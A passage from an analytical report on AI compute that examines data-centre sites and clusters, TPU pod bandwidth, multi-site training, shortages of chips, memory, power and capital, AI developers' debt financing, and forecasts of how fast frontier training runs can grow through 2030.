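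Newer chips may not close the gap. Epoch AI assumes that Horinger's sixth building, due in 2028, will use Huawei's upcoming Ascend 950DT, and projects that it will add 37,000 H100-equivalents on 135 MW, or only about 270 per MW. The projection could change a lot because it relies on a reported capacity of 100,000 chips and an assumption about how full the racks will be.

### A site is not a training run

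Epoch AI counts buildings as one site if they share an owner or operator and are close together, usually within 10 km. The buildings don't have to be on one network, and even when they are, the owner can divide the chips among several customers, or among training, experiments and serving users.

Colossus 2 has three users: SpaceXAI, Anthropic and the coding-software company Cursor. A developer can also use several sites. Anthropic uses New Carlisle and part of Colossus 2, and in May 2026 it signed an agreement to use all of Colossus 1. Data Centre Magazine's *AWS* reports that Anthropic trains its Claude models and serves them to users on Project Rainier, the group of Amazon clusters that includes New Carlisle.

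A cluster is a group of chips that can all work on one job, and the largest site does not necessarily contain the largest cluster. In September 2025, New Carlisle had slightly more compute than Colossus 1. But Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou (2025), in *xAI's Colossus 2*, named Colossus 1 the largest cluster in full operation, with about 200,000 Hopper GPUs and 30,000 GB200s. They excluded Google because it trains across several data centres.

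Pilz and colleagues found that from 2019 to 2025, the largest company-owned systems were consistently about ten times as fast as the largest training runs needed. They estimated the speed each run needed by dividing its compute by its duration, assuming 40% utilisation. The comparison leaves out the experiments before a final run, which also use a lot of compute. A new record site therefore raises the limit on what a developer could train in one place, but it is weak evidence that anyone is running a job of that size.

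### Why pods stopped growing

Inside a site, fast direct links connect chips in much smaller groups. Nvidia's current racks join 72 GPUs. Jouppi and colleagues report that Google's pods grew from 256 TPUs in 2017 to 9,216 in 2025. The last row of the table shows bisection bandwidth per chip, calculated from their figures. Bisection bandwidth is the rate at which one half of a pod can send data to the other half.

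| | v2 | v3 | v4 | v5p | Ironwood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPUs per pod | 256 | 1,024 | 4,096 | 8,960 | 9,216 |
| BF16 peak per pod (10^18 FLOP/s) | 0.01 | 0.13 | 1.1 | 4.1 | 21.3 |
| Bisection bandwidth (TB/s) | 2.0 | 4.5 | 25.6 | 64.0 | 76.8 |
| Bisection bandwidth per TPU (GB/s) | 7.8 | 4.4 | 6.3 | 7.1 | 8.3 |

Google wired its v2 and v3 chips in a flat grid. Quadrupling the number of chips in a flat grid only doubles the number of links across the middle, so bandwidth per chip fell on the v3. The v4 switched to a three-dimensional grid, in which the number of these links grows faster. Bandwidth per chip recovered, although each link was slower than on the v3.

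Over eight years, bisection bandwidth per chip has barely changed, while BF16 performance per chip has risen fiftyfold. Programs that send a lot of data across the whole pod have therefore become harder to run at full speed. Pod size has also almost stopped growing. Google's Ironwood pod has only 3% more chips than its v5p pod, so nearly all of the fivefold gain in pod performance came from faster chips.

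An Ironwood pod has the 8-bit performance of about 21,500 H100s. Matching Colossus 2 would take nearly 70 pods, so a training run on that scale has to span many of them, whether or not they are at the same site.

### Training across several sites

Google trained Gemini 2.5 across more than one data centre using what Jouppi and colleagues call synchronous data-parallel training. "Synchronous" means that all the pods pool their gradients and make the same update before the next step begins.

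The bandwidth this needs is easy to estimate for two sites and a model that uses all its parameters for every token. At 2 bytes per number, each site has to send 2 bytes per parameter in every step. The arithmetic takes 6 FLOP per parameter for each token. To finish sending in the time that the arithmetic takes, the sites need a link with

bandwidth = useful FLOP/s per site ÷ (3 × tokens per site per step)

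in bytes per second in each direction. The size of the model cancels out, because a larger model has more gradients to send but also takes longer to compute them.

Suppose two sites each have 100,000 H100s running at 40% utilisation in BF16, and they split a batch of 40 million tokens evenly. Each site processes its 20 million tokens at 4 × 10^19 useful FLOP per second, so the link between them must carry about 670 GB/s (5.3 terabits per second). That is about 7 MB/s for each chip at a site, roughly a thousandth of a v5p's share of the network between pods. The figure is low because the chips at each site add up their gradients first and send only the total to the other site.

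Two sites like Colossus 2 would need a link of about 16 TB/s between them with the same batch size, if they trained in FP8 at the 33% utilisation that NVIDIA measured on GB300s. Doubling the batch size would halve that. Mixture-of-experts models need more bandwidth, because the sites must exchange gradients for every parameter but each token uses only some of the parameters. A model with ten times as many parameters as it uses per token needs ten times the bandwidth of a dense model. The link has to be somewhat faster than the formula implies, because the gradients only become available during the backward pass.

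Distance causes little delay. A signal takes about 5 milliseconds to travel 1,000 km through optical fibre, whereas one step of a trillion-parameter model would take 3 seconds in the first example. Faults are a bigger problem, because a fault at one site holds up all the others until it is fixed or the run continues without that site. Goodput was lower for Gemini 2.5 than for the smaller Gemini 1.0 run.

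In June 2026, Epoch AI wrote that clusters spanning several campuses were uncommon and had been demonstrated only below the frontier. This is consistent with Google's account if the data centres that trained Gemini 2.5 were close enough to count as one campus. Pilz and colleagues expect companies to spread training runs over distant sites more often as power becomes scarce, because two 4.5 GW sites may be easier to supply with power than one 9 GW site.

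## Which runs short first: chips, memory, power or money?

In late 2026, buyers want more AI chips than suppliers can deliver, and memory probably limits production most. Power limits how fast new sites can open. Money doesn't yet limit the largest buyers, although the five biggest cloud companies now spend more on buildings and equipment than their businesses bring in.

Rental prices for old chips are some of the clearest evidence of the shortage. Oracle told analysts in September that it had renewed or re-let every GPU whose contract ended that quarter, at 20% above the original price (龙, 2026, *甲骨文电话会*). Most of these GPUs were at least four years old, and 97.9% of Oracle's GPUs were in use. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that the price of a GPU-hour rose about 30% across the industry in the first months of 2026.

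### Chips and packaging

Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that the combined computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. In 2023, when Nvidia's H100 arrived, it grew about sixfold. Epoch AI sees signs that growth has slowed further since 2024, but they aren't statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's Rubin chips. Nvidia had recorded no Rubin sales by the end of July 2026.

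These estimates are rough because chipmakers rarely publish unit sales. For most individual chips, the top of Epoch AI's 90% interval is about twice the bottom. But the growth rate fits other data. Large cloud companies have raised capital spending by about 70% a year, and the performance that a dollar buys has grown by 49% a year. Together, these imply growth of about 2.5 times a year.

Supply of the newest chips rose quickly in 2026. Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter, 65% more than in the second. The total computing power of its quarterly shipments doubled to 2 million H100-equivalents, more than all of Colossus 2.

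Peddie's *Google TPU roadmap & custom silicon scaling* reports that forecasts of TPU production in 2026 have also risen, from about 2 million chips to 4 million, with 5 million expected in 2027 and 7 million in 2028. The 2026 figure looks too high. Broadcom shipped about 1.3 million TPUs in the second and third quarters combined, so the other two quarters would have to supply 2.7 million.

Nvidia's finance chief predicted in August that Rubin would bring in about 20% of data-centre revenue in the quarter ending in October. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia expects to sell $20 billion of Vera Rubin systems in Q3* calls this the fastest start for any of the company's data-centre products. Shilov's later report puts actual sales at the same $20 billion. At the estimated rack prices of $7.8–9.1 million, $20 billion buys 160,000 to 185,000 GPUs, or 1.4 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents.

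TSMC makes and packages the chips for both companies, which is the main reason to think that chips could be the limit. Packaging is harder to expand than wafer production. Epoch AI's spending figures for 2025 allow a rough comparison:

| | Spending in 2025 | Price per wafer | Wafers implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic dies | $7.0 billion | $17,500 | 400,000 |
| Packaging | $8.3 billion | $12,000–17,000 | 490,000–690,000 |

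AI chips appear to need more packaging wafers than logic wafers, because the base of each package holds the memory stacks as well as the compute dies. TSMC can shift some logic production from phone and PC chips to AI chips if AI companies pay more. But few other products use its CoWoS packaging, so TSMC needs new equipment to increase packaging output.

The shortage also affects companies that make other kinds of chips. Intel said in October that a lack of packaging, memory and other components had held back its shipments, according to EconoTimes' *Alphabet's Capital Spending Outruns Cash Flow as Intel Faces Supply Limits* (2026).

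Still, TPU shipments rose 65% in one quarter, which is hard to explain if packaging capacity is fixed. TSMC's capacity seems to limit how fast supply can grow from quarter to quarter and to determine which customers get chips first.

### Memory

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is made of stacked DRAM, the working memory in phones and computers. The same factories make HBM and ordinary DRAM, but a gigabyte of HBM takes up more wafer area. When memory makers switch wafers to HBM for AI, other products therefore lose more gigabytes of memory than AI gains.

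AI has increased demand for memory because companies are buying more chips and each new chip carries more memory. Faster matrix units need data at a higher rate, which designers provide partly by adding memory stacks. Inference adds to the demand because a chip also has to hold the intermediate results of every conversation it is handling.

The four largest designers of AI chips spent 2.6 times as much on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in 2025 as in 2024. The market researcher IDC estimates that AI orders and long-term supply agreements had taken about half of the available memory capacity by December 2026.

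Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make most of the world's DRAM. The investment bank Jefferies thinks this gives them unprecedented power over prices, according to *AI Capex Boom Strains Hyperscalers' Cash Flow, DRAM Makers Gain Power* (2026). Jefferies also points to the effective end of Moore's Law, the long trend of fitting more circuits onto a chip. Memory makers used to get more gigabytes from each wafer every year, but now they increasingly have to build factories to raise output.

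The table applies Bernstein's current and forecast HBM prices, $17 and $53 per gigabyte, to every chip, although older chips use cheaper types of HBM.

| Chip | HBM (GB) | GB per H100-equivalent | HBM cost at $17 | HBM cost at $53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 80 | 80 | $1,400 | $4,200 |
| GB200 | 186 | 74 | $3,200 | $9,900 |
| GB300 | 278 | 110 | $4,700 | $14,700 |
| Rubin | 288 | 33 | $4,900 | $15,300 |
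| Ironwood | 192 | 82 | $3,300 | $10,200 |

The increase would add about $10,400 to the cost of each Rubin GPU, or $750,000 per rack. If Nvidia kept its 75% gross margin on the extra cost, the price of a GPU would rise by more than $41,000, from a current estimate of $55,000. That is probably an upper limit, because Nvidia may accept a lower margin and its supply contracts may fix some prices. Server prices also depend on ordinary memory and storage, which have become more expensive.

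The main counterargument is that AI companies can outbid other buyers. IDC expects phone and PC shipments to fall by about 14% in 2026 as memory gets more expensive. This frees capacity for AI, but the shift can't continue at the current rate for long. If AI already uses half the supply, taking all the rest would only double its share.

Rubin also eases the shortage for training, because it provides 3.4 times as much peak FP8 performance as the GB300 for the same amount of HBM. This helps much less with inference. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* includes an estimate, based on global HBM supply, that the memory shipped through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million frontier-model agents at once. Training runs compete with this inference demand for memory.

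### Power

Pilz and colleagues expected in 2025 that power would be harder to supply than chips or money. Epoch AI's rule of thumb is that a data centre draws roughly twice the combined TDP of its chips, so 800,000 Ironwood chips would need about 1.7 GW. The first $20 billion of Rubin racks would need at least another 0.6 GW. One quarter's shipments of these two product lines alone would therefore need about 1.4 times the power of Colossus 2.

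The amount of power added each year also has to grow. If the compute sold grows 2.5-fold a year while energy efficiency improves by 30–40%, each year's new chips need 1.8 to 1.9 times as much power as the previous year's.

Sites take much longer to build than chips take to install. Large US sites take about two years from the start of construction to reach a gigawatt, judging by Epoch AI's dates for these milestones. The dates are approximate because a site may already have 1.2 or 1.5 GW by the time evidence shows that it has passed 1 GW.

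With a two-year lead time and growth of 1.8 to 1.9 times a year, developers have to start work on three to four times as much capacity as they are finishing. They also need grid connections for it, which can take longer to get than the buildings take to build.

Developers have found several ways to shorten the wait for power. One is to generate electricity on site, as xAI did in Memphis with gas turbines. This can cost more than grid power, but developers can afford it because electricity is a small part of the cost of training. On-site generation also requires its own permits. Oracle, which plans to run its New Mexico site on fuel cells, was still applying for an air permit in September.

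Another is to rent sites that already have a connection. Anthropic is taking capacity through the cloud company Fluidstack at five sites, each with 168 to 430 MW of IT power. TeraWulf, Cipher and Hut 8 are developing three of these sites. All three companies started as bitcoin miners and had large power supplies before the AI boom. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) argues that this approach is faster because several developers can build at the same time in different power markets.

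So far, power has grown quickly enough for the largest developers to keep expanding. OpenAI's data-centre capacity grew from 0.2 GW at the end of 2023 to 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. In the quarter that ended in August 2026, Oracle delivered more than 300,000 GPUs and 850 MW of capacity to customers. That capacity was nearly three times the previous quarter's and 73% of the total for the whole previous financial year.

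Oracle's renewals at higher prices also suggest that power isn't the tightest limit. The four-year-old GPUs are probably A100s, and a GB200 does 2.7 times as much BF16 work per joule. An operator with plenty of new chips but too little power would replace the old ones. Oracle kept renting them out, which suggests that new chips were scarce. But many older buildings lack the liquid cooling that a GB200 rack needs, so Oracle may not have been able to replace the old chips.

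However, Microsoft cut its planned capital spending by $5 billion in October because other companies were late in delivering data-centre capacity, as Fitzgerald (2026) reports in *Follow the CAPEX*. Microsoft had the money. It didn't say whether its suppliers were waiting for power, construction or chips. Ruppel (2026), in the company newsletter *Digital Power Digest*, goes further and describes grid strain and local opposition as binding constraints.

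Power shortages therefore delay particular sites, sometimes badly, while the industry keeps adding capacity. A developer that needs one very large site is more exposed to these delays than a cloud company that can place its chips wherever power is available.

### Money: did spending pass cash flow?

In June 2026, Epoch AI compared capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle with their operating cash flow, the cash a business generates before it invests. From 2023 to early 2026, spending grew about 70% a year and cash flow about 23%. If those trends continued, spending would overtake cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. Small changes to the method moved that date by about a quarter in either direction.

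The five companies' capital spending overtook their operating cash flow when expected. *Big Tech Now Spends More on AI Than It Brings In* (Ehsan, 2026) puts their capital spending for January to September at $556.9 billion and their operating cash flow at $542.9 billion. Spending had never before exceeded cash flow in data going back to 2011.

The next table shows free cash flow, which is operating cash flow minus capital spending, for each company's latest quarter. Amazon's figure comes from *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负* (2026), by the Chinese business news service 第一财经, and Oracle's comes from *Oracle Q1 FY2027* (2026), by 24/7 Wall St. Oracle's quarter ended in August and the others' in September.

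| Company | Free cash flow | When Epoch AI's trend turned negative | Planned yearly capital spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | −$33.5 billion | Mid-2026 | $220 billion |
| Alphabet | −$9.1 billion | Early 2027 | $195–205 billion |
| Oracle | −$5.4 billion | Already negative | $90–95 billion |
| Meta | −$2.1 billion | Third quarter of 2027 | $135–145 billion |
| Microsoft | +$18.6 billion | Third quarter of 2028 | $170 billion |
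| All five | −$31.5 billion | Third quarter of 2026 | |

The nine-month deficit was $14 billion, so the group must have had a surplus of about $17 billion in the first half of the year. Alphabet and Meta turned negative much earlier than their own trends implied. Part of Alphabet's shortfall was unusual, because it paid a $5.2 billion EU fine and built up stocks of TPUs to sell. Without the fine, the five companies would still have been $26 billion short.

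A single quarter can exaggerate the change, because Amazon collects much of its cash at the end of the year. Fitzgerald finds that Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft together still had $62 billion of free cash flow over the twelve months to September, down from $209 billion a year earlier.

Companies have covered the difference by spending savings, borrowing, selling shares and returning less to shareholders. Buybacks at the five companies fell by 83% in the first nine months, to $13.6 billion. Alphabet raised $12.4 billion from shares and $29 billion from debt, and Microsoft sold its first US dollar bonds since 2017. Phillips (2026) points out in *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club* that Meta has no urgent need for money because it still holds more than $82 billion in cash and securities.

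Much of the money that large cloud companies have committed doesn't appear in their capital spending yet. The bond manager PIMCO counts $822 billion of future lease payments that these companies have promised but not recorded on their balance sheets, up from $675 billion in February. Alphabet has $924 billion of future purchase commitments.

Investors have become more nervous. *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Nasdaq 100 companies lost more than $1 trillion in value on 30 October, partly because of AI spending. But none of the five companies cut its plans for lack of funds. Amazon's chief executive told analysts, "We can fund this plan", and the company expects to spend considerably more in 2027.

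### How Anthropic borrowed $50 billion

AI developers have much less cash than the cloud companies. Anthropic announced a $50 billion plan for US computing infrastructure in November 2025, when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. Epoch AI's August study of the plan found nearly $50 billion of debt supporting it and concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier compute.

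About $34.5 billion of the debt pays for more than 1 GW of TPU systems. A company created for the purpose borrows the money from investors, who release it in about 16 stages as racks arrive. The company buys the racks and leases them to Anthropic for five years, and Anthropic's payments go to the investors. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom can take over the lease or arrange a sale of the racks, and then covers most of the remaining loss on the protected debt.

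| Part of the debt | Amount | Interest rate | Broadcom's support |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1, senior | $6 billion | 1 point above US Treasury bonds | Yes |
| A2, senior | $24 billion | 5.75% | Yes |
| B, repaid last | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | No |

Another $15.2 billion pays for the five data centres, which have 1.43 GW of IT power in total. Here Google protects the lenders against part of the loss if Fluidstack stops paying rent.

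The B debt shows that some investors would lend against Anthropic's payments and the racks alone, for an extra 2.75 percentage points of interest. The higher rate has little effect on the cost of compute, and a lender's refusal would matter much more. If Anthropic repaid all $34.5 billion in equal instalments over five years, it would pay about $8.1 billion a year at 5.75% and $8.8 billion at 8.5%.

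It's less clear how far this method can grow. Broadcom guarantees 87% of the TPU debt. CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* reports that Broadcom and two investment firms, Apollo and Blackstone, plan to finance more than 20 GW for OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2028. On the terms of the first deal, 20 GW would need up to $690 billion of debt, with Broadcom guaranteeing about $600 billion. Google, the other guarantor, already spends more than its operations bring in. Both guarantors also profit from the sales they support, so a fall in demand for AI would reduce their income just as they had to pay out on their guarantees.

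Epoch AI argues that the developers' revenue is growing as fast as their commitments. According to Epoch AI (2026), the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion by August. Later loans will need less support if that growth continues, but if it slows, lenders will have much larger commitments to worry about than they did in 2025.

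### When money could become the limit

The best argument that money will run short also comes from Epoch AI, in its May article on frontier developers. OpenAI's compute has grown about fourfold a year, faster than the world's total. It could do this because the five best-supplied frontier developers probably used less than half of all AI compute at the end of 2025, which left room for them to take a larger share.

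Once that room is gone, total supply would have to grow fourfold a year to keep the same pace. Performance per dollar grows by 32–49% a year, so spending would have to multiply by about 2.7–3.0 each year. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, it would reach roughly $3 trillion in 2028 and $7–9 trillion in 2029. The 2029 figure is well over 5% of world output, and Epoch AI considers such growth feasible only if AI greatly speeds up the whole economy.

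Analysts expect large cloud companies' capital spending to almost stop growing after 2027. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* puts it at $416 billion in 2025, $777 billion in 2026 and $1.1 trillion in 2027, with almost no further growth through 2030. Such long-range forecasts are often poor. Even Wall Street's forecast of AI capital spending for 2026 rose from about $485 billion in January of that year to about $730 billion by July, according to The Next Web (2026). But if spending did level off, buyers would get more compute each year only from better and cheaper chips.

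The evidence suggests that chips and their memory are the tightest limit through 2027, while limited power delays individual sites. Money is more likely to become the main limit towards the end of the decade, or sooner if revenue is lower than expected.

### How one shortage changes the value of a chip

The best chip to buy depends on what is in short supply. Bernstein estimates that a gigawatt of Rubin costs 17% more than a gigawatt of Blackwell and provides 2.1 times the peak FP8 throughput. Even a developer that could build a second Blackwell site would be better off with Rubin unless Rubin racks cost nearly $20 million each, more than twice Bernstein's estimate of $9.1 million.

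If no power is available for a second site, the developer can get the extra compute only by using more efficient chips. It should then pay at most what that compute will earn, which could be well above $20 million a rack. Scarce memory also gives developers who train in FP8 a reason to choose more efficient chips. At $53 per gigabyte, the HBM for one H100-equivalent costs about $1,700 on Rubin, compared with $4,400 on Ironwood and $5,800 on the GB300.

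A developer with enough power but little money should look for the lowest cost per FLOP, even if the chips use more electricity. In BF16, this favours TPUs when they are priced at what they cost Google, and it can also favour keeping old GPUs that are already paid for.

AI chip buyers don't seem to have been short of money in 2025. According to Epoch AI's data, they spent $47.5 billion on Blackwell chips in the last quarter and only $3 billion on Amazon's Trainium2 and Google's TPU v6e, although those two offered about two to three times as much performance per dollar. But most buyers couldn't buy them, because Amazon and Google kept them for their own data centres.

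That has begun to change now that Google sells TPUs to Anthropic and other outside customers. SemiAnalysis argues that the TPU's cost advantage is large enough to help developers even before they use any TPUs, presumably because being able to buy them gives developers leverage in negotiations with Nvidia.

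## How fast can training runs grow from here?

The compute used to train the largest language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and the cost of training them has grown 3.5-fold, according to Epoch AI. Chip production, site power and capital spending are all growing more slowly. Developers can make up the difference for a few years, for example with longer runs, but growth will probably slow towards the end of the decade. It may have slowed already, but this is hard to tell because developers have disclosed almost nothing about their largest runs since 2025.

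### The largest known runs

Training compute that grows fivefold a year doubles every 5.2 months. Epoch AI estimates with 90% confidence that it grows by a factor of four to six a year, and lists Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

The next table compares Grok 4 with other large models. The estimates for GPT-4, Grok 3 and GPT-4.5 come from Nesov's *Slowdown After 2028* (2025), and those for late 2025 from an online discussion, *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws*.

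| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Basis of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2 × 10^25 | Reported cluster of about 24,000 A100s |
| Grok 3 and GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | about 3 × 10^26 | About 100,000 H100s, with assumed duration and utilisation |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5 × 10^26 | xAI's vague public statements |
| Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 | Late 2025 | 2–5 × 10^26, before reinforcement learning | A guess from the clusters of 2024 |

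None of these developers published its total training compute. When Epoch AI compiled its list of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, it looked for models whose benchmark scores matched those of models known to exceed that amount. This method works less well over time, because better algorithms let newer models reach the same scores with less compute.

The compute used in the largest known training run rose 25-fold in the 28 months from GPT-4 to Grok 4, or about fourfold a year. If it had kept growing fivefold a year after Grok 4, the largest run of December 2026 would have used about 5 × 10^27 FLOP. If no run has used more compute than Grok 4's, growth from GPT-4 to December 2026 has averaged only 2.4-fold a year.

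The second possibility is a serious one. In early 2026, the AI Futures Project checked the predictions in *AI 2027*, its detailed scenario of AI progress from April 2025. Its best guess was that no company had completed a training run substantially larger than GPT-4.5's, though it called its uncertainty extremely wide (*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, 2026). Most of the large sites of 2026 had not yet opened at the time.

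### Where past growth came from

Epoch AI split the growth in training compute since 2018 among three causes, using the ten largest models at each point in time. The table's last column gives each cause's share of that growth on a logarithmic scale, calculated from the median growth rates.

| | Growth per year | 80% interval | Share of growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| More chips | × 1.69 | 1.50–1.91 | 41% |
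| Longer runs | × 1.53 | 1.37–1.71 | 33% |
| Faster chips | × 1.41 | 1.36–1.48 | 27% |
| Training compute, measured directly | × 4.17 | 3.74–4.62 | |

Multiplying the three rates gives growth of only 3.6-fold a year, because Epoch AI doesn't have all three figures for every model. For models with all three figures, the product of the three grew 4.3-fold a year. Utilisation may have added another 10% a year, but Epoch AI has estimates for just 22 models and left it out. Among the five largest models, the number of chips accounts for nearly half of the growth.

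A third of past growth therefore came from longer runs, and these can't keep getting longer. Suppose a developer has to finish a model by a certain date. It can start early, or wait and start with better chips and algorithms. If chips and algorithms together improve at a continuous rate g, a run of length T achieves

result ∝ T × e^(−gT)

This is highest when T = 1/g. Epoch AI estimates that the performance a dollar buys grows 1.35-fold a year and that algorithms improve threefold a year, so g is ln(1.35 × 3), or 1.4 per year. The best run length is then 0.71 years, or 8.6 months (interval: 6 to 14 months). Run length has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. At that rate, it would reach this limit around May 2027 (interval: August 2025 to September 2029).

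The argument is weaker if developers change a run while it is under way. Epoch AI thinks they could add new chips partway through with some engineering effort. Developers also keep training finished models. AI Futures Project thinks GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 are probably continuations of the same base model. If so, it is unclear when such a run began and ended.

### What fivefold growth requires

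If the performance that a dollar buys grows 1.49-fold a year, fivefold growth in compute requires spending on each run to grow

5 ÷ 1.49 = 3.4-fold a year

This is close to the 3.5-fold growth Epoch AI measured. In a fixed number format, performance per dollar grows by about 40% a year, so the required increase is 3.6-fold.

These figures cover the cost of using the chips for one run. The cluster's capital cost can grow more slowly if runs get longer. With run length growing 1.4-fold a year, the cluster's speed has to grow 3.6-fold a year and its capital cost 2.4-fold.

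Nesov gets nearly the same result by comparing clusters. GPT-4's 24,000 A100s could do about 7 × 10^18 FLOP/s in BF16. A cluster of 100,000 H100s in 2024 could do 10^20, and he expected OpenAI's Abilene site to reach 1.1 × 10^21 in 2026. From GPT-4's cluster to Abilene, compute grows roughly 160-fold in four years, or 3.55-fold a year, and he estimates that cost grows 2.35-fold a year.

Power is harder to increase. Compute per watt at the largest sites improves about 1.4-fold a year, so increasing a run's compute fivefold a year without lengthening the run requires 3.6 times as much power each year. The largest site's power grows only 2.3-fold a year. If runs also became 1.4 times longer each year, power would need to grow about 2.6-fold a year, which is still slightly too fast for one site.

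Compute at the largest site grows 3.3-fold a year, and the total computing power of new chips sold grows 2.5-fold. A developer that relied on one site would fall behind the trend of fivefold annual growth in training compute by a factor of 1.5 a year. If its supply grew only as fast as total chip sales, it would fall behind by a factor of 2 a year, so each doubling of its compute from another source would keep it on trend for one more year.

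| Other source of compute | Assumed change | Gain | Time on trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer runs | 100 days to 8.6 months | × 2.6 | 1.4 years |
| Narrower number format | FP8 to FP4 | up to × 2 | up to 1 year |
| Higher utilisation | 33% to 50% | × 1.5 | 0.6 years |
| Larger share of the world's chips | One-eighth to one-half | × 4 | 2 years |

These add up to about five years in the best case, but they will probably last much less. Developers have tested FP4 training only on runs far below the frontier, and even moving from BF16 to FP8 made H100s only about 1.5 times as fast in Patel and Nishball's benchmark.

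The largest item in the table is the hardest to achieve, because several developers want the same chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10–15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20%. If the two started at 20% and quadrupled their compute each year while the world's total tripled, their share would double in two and a half years and reach about 80% within five. Their compute could then hardly grow faster than the world's total.

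A single run can also take a larger share of a developer's own chips. In March 2025, a run on all of Colossus 1 would have used about 2% of the world's AI compute. If that share doubled every year, it would reach 16% in early 2028, which is more than OpenAI's whole share in 2025, and 64% in early 2030.

Training across several sites lets one run use more of the chips a developer already has. OpenAI uses Abilene and shares Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta. Together, the two sites have 1.75 times the compute of Abilene alone, enough to cover a single site's 1.5-fold annual shortfall for about 16 months. Microsoft would have to give up its own use of the Atlanta site during the run.

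### If spending triples, doubles or stops growing

The next table shows how much a run could grow in four years. The ranges assume that the compute a dollar buys grows by 32–49% a year and that the developer puts all the extra money into its largest run.

| Spending on the largest run | Compute per year | Compute after four years | Cost of a run that costs $1 billion now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grows 3.4- to 3.8-fold a year | × 5 | × 625 | $130–210 billion |
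| Triples each year | × 4.0–4.5 | × 250–400 | $81 billion |
| Doubles each year | × 2.6–3.0 | × 50–80 | $16 billion |
| Stops growing | × 1.3–1.5 | × 3–5 | $1 billion |

Leading developers are still on or above the path in the second row. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that OpenAI's total compute spending triples each year and Anthropic's quadruples. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. But these totals include experiments and serving users, so spending on the largest training run could be growing more slowly.

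The companies that build the data centres increase their capital spending by only about 70% a year. At that rate, compute could grow 2.2- to 2.5-fold a year, which falls between the last two rows of the table.

Power makes the upper rows even harder to reach, since the power needed per dollar of chips has stayed roughly flat. Colossus 2 has about 1.2 GW of IT power. A developer that started with a run on the whole site and tripled its spending on chips each year would need about 100 GW after four years. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), the compute supplement to *AI 2027*, forecasts 62 GW for all the world's AI data centres in 2027. Even doubling spending each year would require about 20 GW in late 2030, more than twice the 9 GW that Pilz and colleagues' trend gives for the largest site in mid-2030.

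A run that uses less than a full site today has more room to grow before it meets these limits. For runs that fill the largest sites, growth of two to three times a year seems more realistic after 2027 than four or five times.

### Nesov's slowdown after 2028

Nesov expects the current pace to last until about 2028. At his rates, the largest training system would cost about $140 billion in 2028, which he calls borderline plausible, and $770 billion in 2030. He doubts anyone could pay for the 2030 system unless AI has become a transformative commercial success by then.

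When spending stops growing, compute can grow only as fast as hardware gets cheaper, which he puts at 1.4-fold a year. He calculates that training systems will become about 2,000 times faster between 2022 and 2028. Repeating that gain at 1.4-fold a year would take another 22 years, until about 2050.

A commenter on Nesov's post objects that hardware would get cheaper faster than this, because chipmakers would have to cut their margins when demand stopped growing. The commenter multiplies chip efficiency, chip production and one run's share of all chips, as Dean does. After the slowdown, this gives growth of about 1.56-fold a year, from a 1.2-fold gain in efficiency multiplied by a 1.3-fold gain in production.

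Nesov replies that margins can fall only once. In his example of an H100 cluster, removing nearly all of Nvidia's margin would cut the total cost by 62%, equivalent to 2.8 years of progress at 1.4-fold a year. Google already pays much lower margins for its TPUs, so it would gain less. The next 2,000-fold gain would take 22 years at 1.4-fold a year and 17 years at 1.56-fold, a severe slowdown in either case.

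The more important uncertainty is when spending will stop growing. The combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic rose from $30 billion to $105 billion in the first eight months of 2026, which makes a $140 billion system in 2028 seem more plausible than when Nesov wrote. A $770 billion system would cost about as much as analysts expect the large cloud companies to spend in total in 2026.

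### Epoch AI's continuation to 2030

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* extends current trends and finds that the largest models of 2030 would use 1,000 times as much compute as the largest at the time of writing. They would require gigawatts of power and hundreds of billions of dollars of investment. Epoch AI's web page *What will AI look like in 2030?* states that Google DeepMind commissioned the report but that the views are the authors' own.

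If the starting point is Grok 4, the result is about 5 × 10^29 FLOP, and compute would have to grow about fourfold a year. In an earlier study, Epoch AI found that runs of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030, based on the expansion plans of chip factories and electricity suppliers. A run of that size would exceed GPT-4 in compute by about the same factor as GPT-4 exceeded GPT-2, which was released in 2019.

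The 2030 report assumes that AI developers' revenue keeps tripling each year. It also lists events that could end the trend, including a loss of investor confidence, tight regulation, and shortages of chips or energy.

By May 2026, Epoch AI had become more cautious about the end of the decade, because the leading developers will run out of other companies' compute to absorb. It doesn't predict a sudden halt. Even if capital spending stayed flat, the world's stock of chips would grow for years, and companies could train new models with the compute they already had.

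### The AI 2027 compute forecast

Dean forecast in April 2025 that the world's stock of AI compute would grow 2.25-fold a year, reaching the equivalent of 100 million H100s at the end of 2027. He expected the leading developer's share to grow 1.5-fold a year, so that developer's compute would grow 3.4-fold a year.

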